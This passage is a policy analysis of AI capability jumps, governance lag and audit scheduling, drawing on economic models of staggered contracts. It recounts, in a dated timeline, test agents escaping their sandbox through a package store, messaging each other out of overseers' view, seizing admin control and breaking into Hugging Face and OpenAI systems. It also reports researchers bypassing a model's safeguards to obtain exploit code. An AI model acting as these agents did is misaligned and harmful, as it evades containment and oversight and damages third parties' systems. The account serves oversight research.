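The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% around October of that year. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI reports that since the first of these models appeared in September 2024, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models not trained to do this. In a separate comparison of four measures of progress, Epoch AI found that three had accelerated, and that two straight lines with a break between them fitted the data best.

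A lasting change in the pace of progress stops surprising reviewers once they revise their forecasts, but that can take a while. Epoch's analysis of the April 2024 break included a model released in November 2025, so the analysis came at least 19 months after the break. An auditor who reviewed systems yearly and waited for that analysis before updating their forecast would have relied on the old trend in at least one review after the break.

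A second acceleration seems to have begun in late 2025, at least at Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks there in 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, METR's estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

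Outsiders can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

Writers also disagree about whether the new data show a faster trend or a single step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could fit a step at Mythos Preview followed by the old rate of progress, but argues that adding Anthropic's unreleased models rules this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, combined the two, fitting the same data with a step at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and thought the fit was quite good. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that a single result above the trend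 might come from an increase in training compute that the company can't sustain.

A faster trend is easier for reviewers to handle than a sudden step, because they can measure the new rate of improvement and review more often. A step would already be over by the time they noticed it, and the next might come at any point in the review cycle. The data don't settle which has happened, but a step combined with a faster trend seems at least as plausible as either alone.

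### Scores that started near zero

Some of the largest recent gains are on very new benchmarks. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The same announcement gave about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released weeks earlier.

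A sixteenfold rise in 13 months looks like a very large jump, but there was no established trend to compare it with. The scoring is also all-or-nothing. If a project had ten independent parts and failed when any one failed, raising the success rate on each part from 69% to 92% would produce the whole increase. The increase would still matter a great deal to a freelancer, whose client wants the finished project.

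In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed measuring how much of its research and development AI performs. Claude led less than 1% of this work in February 2026 and about 26% in August, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. To build the measure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation.

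Anthropic counts AI as leading a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached at least the level below, where people and AI collaborate. Many tasks could therefore have reached the leading level within a few months even if Claude had improved steadily at all of them. Anthropic's own model also produced the ratings. The direction of the change is hard to doubt, but the figures can't show how much of it was a surprise.

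Evidence from ordinary work suggests caution about benchmark gains. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's actual horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

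This is less reassuring for hacking than for office work, because AI has improved fastest where software can check the answer, and it is usually easy to check whether an attack has worked.

### How many releases fall between two reviews

Gomez and colleagues' figure of one major release every 110 days implies one or two in six months. Anthropic made at least three in the first half of 2026, all within 70 days: Opus 4.6 on February 5, Mythos Preview on April 7 (to selected partners only) and Opus 4.7 on April 16. OpenAI kept a similar pace, releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by early May.

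Most releases aren't jumps. On Anthropic's index, only Mythos Preview was clearly above the old trend. Requiring a full review of every release would have caught it, but would also have meant reviewing two releases that were roughly as capable as the trend predicted.

Independent evaluators already struggle to keep up with new releases. METR says that measuring one model's time horizon usually takes at least one or two weeks, and that it can't cover every notable release. In May 2026 it had no figures for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

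### How well forecasters predicted the gains

Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that the best time horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt found that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but without any very large jumps. At that year's doubling time of 135 days, the eight-hour scenario was about eight months too early.

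The next forecasting errors were mostly underestimates. On January 14, 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) called the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, but warned that the new measurement was very noisy.

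Forecasts of AI's effect on its own development did worse. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings imply a factor of about 1.7, which they called "very unexpected". Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. After METR's report, all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

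Mowshowitz was less surprised and thought others should have been too, because the companies had been saying much the same thing. Six weeks earlier, in its documentation for Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. A reviewer who read such documents closely would have been less surprised in November, and one with access to the internal data might not have been surprised at all.

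### How much of the record is surprise

The table compares the main cases on the same scale. The ratios are illustrative and were calculated from published estimates, assuming in each case that reviewers had extended the earlier trend.

| Change | Jump ratio | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, from April 2024 | 1.9 | Becomes 1 once reviewers adopt the new trend |
| METR's time horizons, from October 2024 | 1.4 | Becomes 1 once reviewers adopt the new trend |
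| Time horizon, Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | Anything from about 0.1 to 6.4 |
| Anthropic's index, Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | About 3 | One model, over two months |
| Anthropic's index, since October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis |
| Models from all developers, since October 2025 | 1.4 | May reflect how companies tune their models |

By the last two estimates, about 30% to 50% of the past year's gain was beyond what the old trend predicted, so fast but predictable growth accounts for at least half of it. Premise 1 is true, but the surprises so far have been modest compared with the predictable growth, and much of the failure of yearly reviews would have happened without them.

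Reviewers could respond by planning for twice the expected progress, but on a yearly schedule with a four-month doubling time, the safeguards would then have to suit a model 64 times as capable instead of 8 times. On a quarterly schedule, the same precaution raises the margin only from 1.7 times to 2.8 times. Frequent scheduled reviews can therefore allow for a faster trend with a fairly small increase in the margin.

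Periodic reviews handle sudden jumps less well. Mythos Preview alone gained about 8 index points, twice what the old trend predicted for a quarter. An index also averages over many abilities, so a dangerous one such as network hacking can rise faster than the total, especially when success depends on getting every step right. The case for event-triggered review is strongest for abilities like that.

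## Governance lag: its stages, its size and what it costs

The **governance lag** is the time between a change in capability and the completed oversight response. How much an unexpected gain in capability matters depends on the length of this lag and what happens during it. The argument for triggers assumes that risk rises during the lag (premise 2) and that a review during the lag would lead to a decision that lowers the risk (premise 3). Two episodes from the summer of 2026 left records detailed enough to test both premises.

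### The stages of a late response

The lag has five stages: detection, waiting, review, decision and implementation. Detection is when somebody notices that the model has changed, and waiting lasts from then until a review begins. Implementation means carrying out the decision, such as by withdrawing the model or adding a safeguard. Periodic review doesn't require anyone to notice a change first, so the whole period until the next review date counts as waiting.

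Kestrel's developer brought in the version that could break into networks on August 1, and the next audit began 167 days later. Suppose the audit takes three weeks, the board takes another week to decide, and engineers need two days to remove the model's command-line access. The lag is then 197 days, and the wait for the audit accounts for 85% of it. If the new version had triggered a review within five days, the lag would have been 35 days. No trigger could have brought it below 30 days, because the audit, decision and removal take that long.

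Kestrel is a case of **assessment lag**, in which a model has changed and nobody has rechecked it. **Rule lag** occurs when the rule is out of date, for instance because its threshold no longer singles out the most dangerous models. This can happen even if a regulator checks every model on time. Rule lag has the same five stages, but somebody has to notice a change across the whole field, and a legislature or government agency usually makes the decision.

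### How long a change waits for the next date

If reviews take place every *T* months and a jump is equally likely at any moment, the average wait between a jump and the next review is *T*/2. That is six months for yearly reviews, three months for six-monthly reviews and about six and a half weeks for quarterly ones. The wait is almost the full *T* if the jump comes just after a review. Kestrel's wait of 167 days was slightly shorter than the 183-day average for yearly reviews.

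When the intervals are irregular, the average wait is more than half the average interval, because a jump is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. Suppose the gaps alternate between 3 and 6 months. A third of jumps fall in the short gaps and wait 1.5 months on average, and two-thirds fall in the long gaps and wait 3 months. The overall average is 2.5 months, although half the average gap is only 2.25. The general formula is

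mean waiting time = E[*T*²] / (2E[*T*]),

where E stands for the average over all the gaps. In the example, E[*T*²] is (9 + 36)/2 = 22.5 and E[*T*] is 4.5, which gives 22.5/9 = 2.5 months.

A single postponement can therefore have a larger effect than it seems to. If one yearly audit is six months late and the next returns to the original schedule, the two gaps are 18 and 6 months. The average wait over those two years rises from 6 months to 7.5, even though the number of audits is the same.

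These formulas assume that the timing of jumps is unrelated to the review dates. A developer who knows the audit date could release a new version the day after, making the wait close to *T* every time.

By the same formulas, an event-triggered review starts sooner on average than a periodic one only if detecting the event and arranging the review together take less than *T*/2. That should be easy when the alternative is a yearly audit, but when the alternative is a quarterly review, the limit is about 46 days.

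### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could install software from a package store on OpenAI's research network, and they used the store to get around both restrictions. The timeline below comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

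| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left a note for other agents in the package store | No known response |
| May 26 | Used the store to reach the internet | An internal team noticed at around this time |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the store and scanned the network | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test didn't need to stop |
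| July 4–6 | Overloaded the store until it failed | Security staff opened an incident, rebuilt the store and blocked the flaws they had found |
| July 7–8 | Found another way onto the internet | OpenAI had just restarted its hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | Ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| July 16 | Were attacking OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
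| July 19 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| July 20–21 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, then said so publicly |
| July 25 | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

OpenAI began stopping the tests 54 days after the agents first got onto the internet. With quarterly reviews, the average time between a change at a random moment and the next review would have been shorter than that.

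The main problem was getting information to the right people, not detecting what the agents were doing. An internal team had seen both the agents' messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, and the staff who investigated the June alert also discovered that agents were using the store as a message board. But the leaders in charge of the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or realize how much the communication between agents mattered.

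OpenAI staff promptly began responding to alerts about the agents on June 27, July 5 and July 19, but only the third investigation led OpenAI to shut the tests down. In June, staff let the test continue. In early July, they fixed particular flaws and restarted testing, and the agents were back on the internet about a day later. If staff had stopped the test for good in June, they would have acted two weeks before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

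According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face detected the attack with software that uses a language model to pick out real threats from routine security data. The company had cut the agents off six days before the alert that led OpenAI to act. That alert concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI connected this activity to the attack on Hugging Face the next day, when it found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

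### Six days on site, four weeks to a report

The outside review began ten days after the July 19 alert. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29, and three researchers started work that evening. They planned to finish on July 31, but OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6 to run more experiments and clear up questions about the data, and again on August 15 and 16 to study a fuller set of records. They published their report on August 26.

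The extra time improved the findings. For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of a break-in. On the third visit, they received an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen because the agents had used the main message board. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name. If the review had ended after two days as planned, they might have published that mistake.

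More time couldn't make up for the limits on access. OpenAI had cut off access to the model responsible for most of the activity, so the researchers couldn't test it. They also had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves. The review covered June 26 to July 13, which left out the first signs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's network.

The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The researchers could examine why the agents behaved as they did, but not why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on June 27, which is probably the more important question for studying governance lag.

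Charnock and colleagues point out that developers and evaluators can speed up this kind of review by agreeing on access in advance. That might have saved some of the ten days before the researchers arrived, but it would have helped less during the next four weeks, when the main difficulties were incomplete data and the large number of transcripts.

### Two Anthropic models withdrawn for 19 days

The other episode began on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

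After learning of Amazon's report, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 12. Kahn (2026) reports that the order barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access, including those inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary confirmed this. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

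The government withdrew the models within three days of their release and did most of the reviewing afterward. A faster trigger could have brought the withdrawal forward by three days at most. After the withdrawal, officials and Anthropic spent over two weeks examining the evidence and preparing a new safeguard.

Whether the withdrawal made anyone safer is disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that Amazon's method revealed no hacking ability unique to the new models. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the exploit code. It names eight of the models tested, including two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, the added risk was close to zero by the standard Delaney and colleagues propose, and premise 2 fails in this case.

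The Trump administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the export controls. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but its account is easier to check because Anthropic names the models it used for comparison.

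The review led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company complained that governments have no agreed standard for when a way around a model's safeguards is serious enough to justify action, and it is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Such a standard could speed up decisions, and it might have kept Fable 5 available if the flaw was as minor as Anthropic believes.

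### Thresholds that go out of date

Rule lag can last much longer. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. Only a handful of models exceeded that threshold when the Act passed, according to the chairs who led drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028.

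The Commission has known about the problem for some time, and it can change the threshold without new legislation. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. The following February, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Counting only from the first of these reports, the decision had been pending for more than eight months.

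In Europe, the more immediate problem with an outdated threshold is that it will cover too many models, including some far from the frontier, not that dangerous models will escape review. If the AI Office had to supervise hundreds of models with a staff meant for a few, rule lag would cause assessment lag, because each check would take longer or be less thorough.

The American states may face the same difficulty with their threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to exceed it was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. It projects about 30 such models when the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The states' revenue test should still exempt smaller developers from most of the duties.

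If the European code were revised every two years, as its chairs propose, a new development would wait an average of 12 months before a revision began. The average lag would be 21 months if each revision took nine months, as the original drafting did, though the chairs expect later revisions to need less work. They also propose emergency updates that could take effect immediately, but somebody would first have to notice the problem. The chairs warn that nobody at the AI Office has the job of following developments at the frontier, and they want a separate unit to do this.

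ARI, a US advocacy group, criticizes California's SB 53 for lacking "updateability", mainly out of concern that Congress might copy the law. California passes hundreds of bills a year and could probably amend SB 53, but changing a federal law can take years even when legislators agree. ARI therefore wants any federal version to let an agency adjust which models and developers the law covers. However, the European case suggests that an agency with this power can be slow too.

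### What a late review costs

Delay in reviewing AI systems matters less if people are slow to adopt new capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI affects the world mainly as people adopt it, and that adoption is much slower than progress in the laboratory. Organizations have to change how they work, and they are especially cautious where mistakes could be dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign both the buildings and the work. If AI follows this pattern, few hospitals or banks will rely on a new capability by the next six-monthly review.

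Waiting can also make a review better, because an auditor who arrives three months after a release can study how people are using the model. Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, discuss the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change early, when its effects are hardest to predict.

But some harms don't require wide adoption. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no customers, and OpenAI never intended to release it. Four days after OpenAI restarted its hacking tests, agents were running code on another company's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their own models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Criminals also don't need institutional approval, such as a hospital board's, to adopt a new hacking tool.

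Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary defenses did a lot to limit the damage. Hugging Face detected the attack and ended it within days. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, and METR thinks these would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. The attack was therefore partly a failure of containment, but a model's abilities still caused harm before anyone had adopted the model.

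How much a shorter interval helps depends on how quickly harm follows a jump. If harm per day rises steadily from zero as more people adopt a new ability, the total harm after a wait of *w* is proportional to *w*². For reviews every *T* months, the average of *w*² is *T*²/3, so halving the interval cuts the expected harm by three-quarters. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, delay does little harm at first, but moving from yearly to six-monthly reviews would still prevent most of the harm that yearly reviews allow.

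Now suppose all the harm occurs on the fourth day after the jump. A periodic review can help only if it starts within those four days and finishes in time. The chance that it starts within them is 4% with quarterly reviews and 1% with yearly ones. For harm this fast, developers need a gate or better containment, because there isn't enough time for a look-back review, whether it is scheduled or triggered after the jump.

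Triggers should be most useful between these extremes, when harm takes weeks to develop or follows warning signs. The Hugging Face attack had such signs. The agents first reached the internet 46 days before they ran code on Hugging Face's servers, so OpenAI had time to act. Premise 2 seems well supported for hacking and risky internal use, but less so for abilities that matter only after organizations have reorganized around them.

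### Where the time went

The table divides each lag into the part that a better trigger could shorten and the parts it couldn't.

| Case | Before a review began | Review and decision | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel (invented), from August 1 | 167 days | 28 days | 2 days |
| OpenAI's own response, from May 26 | 32 days | 22 days | 6 days |
| METR and Redwood Research, from the July 19 alert | 10 days | 28 days, up to publication | Not part of the review |
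| Export controls, from the June 9 release | 3 days at most | 18 days | 1 day |
| EU threshold, from the July 2025 report | Problem already known | More than 8 months | Not started by April 2026 |

Waiting was the longest stage for OpenAI if the June 27 review counts as the first. A good trigger in late May could have brought the review forward by up to 32 days, but it might only have led to the same decision sooner. When staff chose not to stop the test in June, the agents had already gained administrator control of the package store. The evidence was weaker in May, so staff would have had even less reason to stop the test then. Review was the longest stage in the METR case and after the export-control order, while the EU threshold has been delayed at the decision stage.

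Premise 3 is therefore true of some reviews and false of others. The July 19 investigation led OpenAI to shut down the model, and the dispute over Fable 5 led to a new filter. The outside review came too late to affect the shutdown, though OpenAI says the review informed its own analysis. According to Axios, when the review ended, OpenAI was still pausing some model work and delaying the release of its next model, Astra, while it reconsidered its safety practices. It isn't clear how much the outside findings contributed to those choices.

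The law doesn't always require a decision either. ARI notes that under SB 53, a developer that discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty to reduce it. A developer can also drop one of its safety commitments by publishing a new policy. An earlier review in California would lower the risk only if the developer chose to act on the findings.

To improve its own decision stage, OpenAI is writing rules that specify which model behavior staff must escalate, what response each level of severity requires, and who can pause or end a test. If those rules had existed on June 27, the staff on call might not have had to decide for themselves whether a model's network scan during a test was serious enough to stop the run.

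## Fixed schedules in economics: staggered contracts and what they imply for audits

If a single developer is reviewed once a year at evenly spaced dates, a capability jump goes unreviewed for six months on average. When a jump reaches several developers at once, the outcome also depends on how their review dates are timed relative to one another and whether each company bases its decisions on what the others do. Economists have studied the same problem in wages and prices since the 1970s. Applying their work to AI audits is an analogy, and all the audit numbers below are illustrative.

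### Taylor's contracts and Calvo's lottery

In the 1970s, macroeconomists began to assume that people forecast sensibly from the information they have, an idea called rational expectations. But if workers and firms see what is coming, it is hard to explain why wages, prices and unemployment take so long to settle after a shock. In the first models to combine sticky prices with rational expectations, prices could still change every period. Taylor (2016), in *The Staying Power of Staggered Wage and Price Setting Models in Macroeconomics*, recalls that such models fell far short of matching the persistence in real data.

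Taylor's model, from 1979 and 1980, has contracts of fixed length that begin on different dates. Half the workforce might sign a one-year contract every January and the other half every July. After a shock in February, some wages can't change until July, and the rest can't change until the following January. Taylor's *Aggregate Dynamics and Staggered Contracts* (1980) compared the model with US unemployment from 1954 to 1976. With contracts of three or four quarters, the model produced a pattern similar to the data, in which the effect of a shock grew for a few quarters and then faded.

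Real contracts vary in length. Taylor estimated that the most common length in the United States was three quarters, which covered 24% of workers. Guillermo Calvo, then a colleague at Columbia University, saw the estimates and proposed a simplification, published in 1983. In Calvo's model every contract has the same chance of expiring at any moment, however old it is. This appealed to economists because they no longer had to track the age of every contract. Firms in the model choose the size of a price change but not its timing (Golosov and Lucas, *Menu Costs and Phillips Curves*, 2007). For example, a firm with a 25% chance of resetting its price each quarter does so once a year on average (Reed College course text, 2019).

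For wages, Taylor's version fits the evidence better. In a survey of 17,000 European firms, about 60% changed wages once a year, and studies of France, Iceland and the United States found a sharp peak in wage changes at 12 months. Most audit rules, including Illinois's yearly audit, also resemble Taylor's model. Random inspections, or ad hoc reviews done whenever an evaluator has staff free, would be closest to Calvo's lottery.

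### From prices to safeguards

| In the economic models | In AI oversight | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Price or wage | Level of a model's safeguards | A price is one number, while safeguards are many measures with no common unit |
| Contract | Period between two audits | A contract holds the wage still, but a developer can strengthen its safeguards at any time |
| Shock | Capability jump | A monetary shock reaches the whole economy, but a jump may begin at one developer |
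| Average price | Average level of safeguards | Attackers can pick the weakest model, so the average may hide the danger |

The contract is the weakest part of the analogy. A developer that notices a capability jump can respond the next day, and an audit doesn't guarantee a response. The models therefore describe an industry in which companies change their safeguards only when an audit prompts them to.

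*Are State- and Time-Dependent Models Really Different?* (Alvarez, Lippi and Passadore, 2017) describes a variant in which firms must pay to find out their current costs. Between observations, such a firm keeps its old price because it doesn't know the price has become wrong. This variant is closer to oversight because the schedule determines when the firm learns something, which is also the main thing an audit date determines.

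### One jump under two schedules

Suppose many developers are each audited once a year on average. On the same day, a new training method gives all their models the ability to break into networks. Each audit leads immediately to adequate safeguards, so the only delay is the wait for the audit.

Let *T* be the average interval between audits. On Taylor's schedule, with audit dates spread evenly over the year, the share of developers still waiting for an audit after *t* months is 1 − *t*/*T*, which falls in a straight line to zero at *T*. On Calvo's schedule, the share is e^(−*t*/*T*), which falls quickly at first, then more slowly, and never reaches zero.

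| Months after the jump | Still waiting, fixed dates | Still waiting, random dates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 78% |
| 6 | 50% | 61% |
| 12 | 0% | 37% |
| 24 | 0% | 14% |

The two schedules hardly differ in the first quarter. They differ more later because, with random dates, auditors return to some developers before they have reached others. Both schedules average one audit per developer per year, but with random dates 37% of developers get none in the first year.

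The area under each curve is the average wait per developer. For fixed dates the area is a triangle of size *T*/2, or six months, while for random dates it is *T*, or 12 months. The formula for irregular gaps in the previous section gives the same answer, since E[*T*²] is twice the square of the average gap when audits arrive at random. *Selection and Monetary Non-Neutrality in Time-Dependent Pricing Models* (Carvalho and Schwartzman, 2015) proves that equal fixed intervals give the smallest total effect of all schedules with the same average frequency.

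The difference is larger for the developer that waits longest. If four developers have yearly audits spaced three months apart, the last one waits 10.5 months on average and never more than 12. With random audits at the same average rate, the last one waits about 25 months on average. A regulator who chose random dates would need some other benefit to justify the longer wait, such as making it harder for developers to prepare.

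Carvalho and Schwartzman also show that uneven treatment lengthens the response. If one developer is audited quarterly and another yearly, they use five audits a year between them, and their average wait is 3.75 months. Auditing each of them every 4.8 months would use the same five audits a year and cut the average wait to 2.4 months. The uneven schedule could still be better if the developer with quarterly audits had the more dangerous models.

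Neither schedule reacts to the size of the jump. Alvarez and colleagues show that in time-dependent models, a shock twice as large has exactly twice the effect on prices at every date, because it doesn't bring any reset forward. An auditor on a fixed schedule would arrive on the same day whether a model had become slightly better at hacking or could suddenly attack a power grid. In *New Pricing Models, Same Old Phillips Curves?*, Auclert, Rigato and colleagues (2022) note that in practice, firms tend to change prices more often when inflation is higher. Calvo's model can't explain this, which led economists to models where the gap itself prompts the change.

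### How a shock outlasts the longest contract

The argument so far assumes that each developer moves straight to the right level at its audit, so a yearly schedule clears the whole backlog in a year. Taylor's main result is that one round of contracts is not enough when each contract depends on the others.

A union negotiating in July looks at what other workers got in January, because those contracts still have six months to run. It also considers what they will probably get next January, while its own contract is in force. In the simplest version of the model, contracts last two periods and half of them come up for renewal in each. The new contract wage, *x*ₜ, is

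*x*ₜ = ½(*x*ₜ₋₁ + expected *x*ₜ₊₁) + an adjustment for expected demand.

January's wages affect July's, which affect the next January's, so a contract continues to affect wages after it expires. In one of Taylor's 1980 examples, one group's contract sets wages 10% too high. The average wage is 5% too high at first and about 8% too high in the next period, as the other group responds. It is still about 2% too high in the fifth period, although the original contract ended after the second.

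Taylor called this the contract multiplier. The survey cites a review of price data which found that the real effects of monetary shocks last three to five times as long as individual prices do. Without staggering, this chain would not exist. Olivier Blanchard, an MIT economist, notes that if firms and workers could reset prices and wages continuously, the adjustment would be instant.

Economists disagree about how strong the contract multiplier is. Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan argued in 2000 that, under realistic assumptions about how firms maximize profits, it was too weak to explain the persistence in the data. Critics replied that their paper assumed contracts of only one quarter and expected the multiplier to explain persistence that had other causes. In either case, the multiplier's strength depends on how much weight each firm gives to the others, which nobody has measured for AI developers.

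### Four developers a quarter apart

Suppose Kestrel's developer is audited in January and three rivals are audited in April, July and October. Just before the January audit, all four companies' models gain the ability to break into networks. The old level of safeguards is 0 and the level now needed is 1. At its audit, each developer sets its safeguards halfway between the needed level and the current average of the other three.

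Kestrel's developer is audited first. The others are all at 0, so it moves to 0.50. In April the second developer sees one rival at 0.50 and two at 0, an average of 0.17, and moves to 0.58. The third moves to 0.68 in July and the fourth to 0.79 in October. After this first round, every developer has had an audit and every auditor knew the right level, but the average is only about 64% of what is needed. It reaches 90% after the second round and 97% after the third.

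This makes the developers more backward-looking than Taylor's workers, who also anticipate later contracts. If each developer correctly forecast its rivals' safeguards over the year until its own next audit, the first round would bring the average to 85%. Foresight would shrink the problem considerably but not remove it, because the developers audited first would know that some rivals will stay at 0 for months.

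The result also depends on how much weight the developers give to rivals. If that weight were a quarter instead of half, the first round would end at 85% even without foresight. If it were three-quarters, the round would end at 36%.

### What the rule compares a developer with

Rules differ in which competitors they compare a developer with. A requirement for "state of the art" safeguards uses the best in the industry. The comparison is with the weakest when a clause lets a company relax its safeguards because a competitor has released an equally risky model without them. The table repeats the four audits with half the weight on each comparison.

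| Half the weight goes to | January | April | July | October | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best rival | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 77% |
| The average rival | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 64% |
| The weakest rival | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 56% |
| Nobody, only the needed level | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

A state-of-the-art rule works fairly well once one developer has moved, but it has no effect at the January audit, when no rival is ahead. The competitor clause is slowest because, until October, each developer can point to a rival that hasn't been audited yet.

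Developers have a good reason to consider competitors, because strong safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can get the same help from another. Delaney and colleagues' marginal-risk test and Anthropic's defense of Fable 5 both make this point. But when each developer applies this reasoning separately, each may be right that its own model adds little risk, while all of them keep their safeguards below the level the new capability calls for.

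The EU code's "similarly safe or safer" rule compares a model with an approved reference model. If the reference model was assessed before a jump in what attackers can do, the outdated assessment also applies to every model that relies on it, until the reference model loses its status.

In Taylor's model, the more the central bank accommodates a rise in prices, the longer the rise lasts, because everyone expects everyone else's prices to stay high. An audit rule that states the required level outright works like a strict central bank. But somebody must keep that level up to date, which can be slow, as the EU's threshold for systemic risk shows.

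### Staggered or simultaneous audits

A regulator could avoid the sequence by auditing all four developers in the same month. The average wait after a randomly timed jump would still be six months, but the industry's wait would depend more on when the jump happened. A jump in February would leave the whole industry unreviewed until January, while a jump in December would leave it unreviewed for a few weeks. Japan's spring wage round, the Shunto, has a similar effect, and a comparison of Japan with the United States and Germany found that monetary shocks had more impact when few wages were changing.

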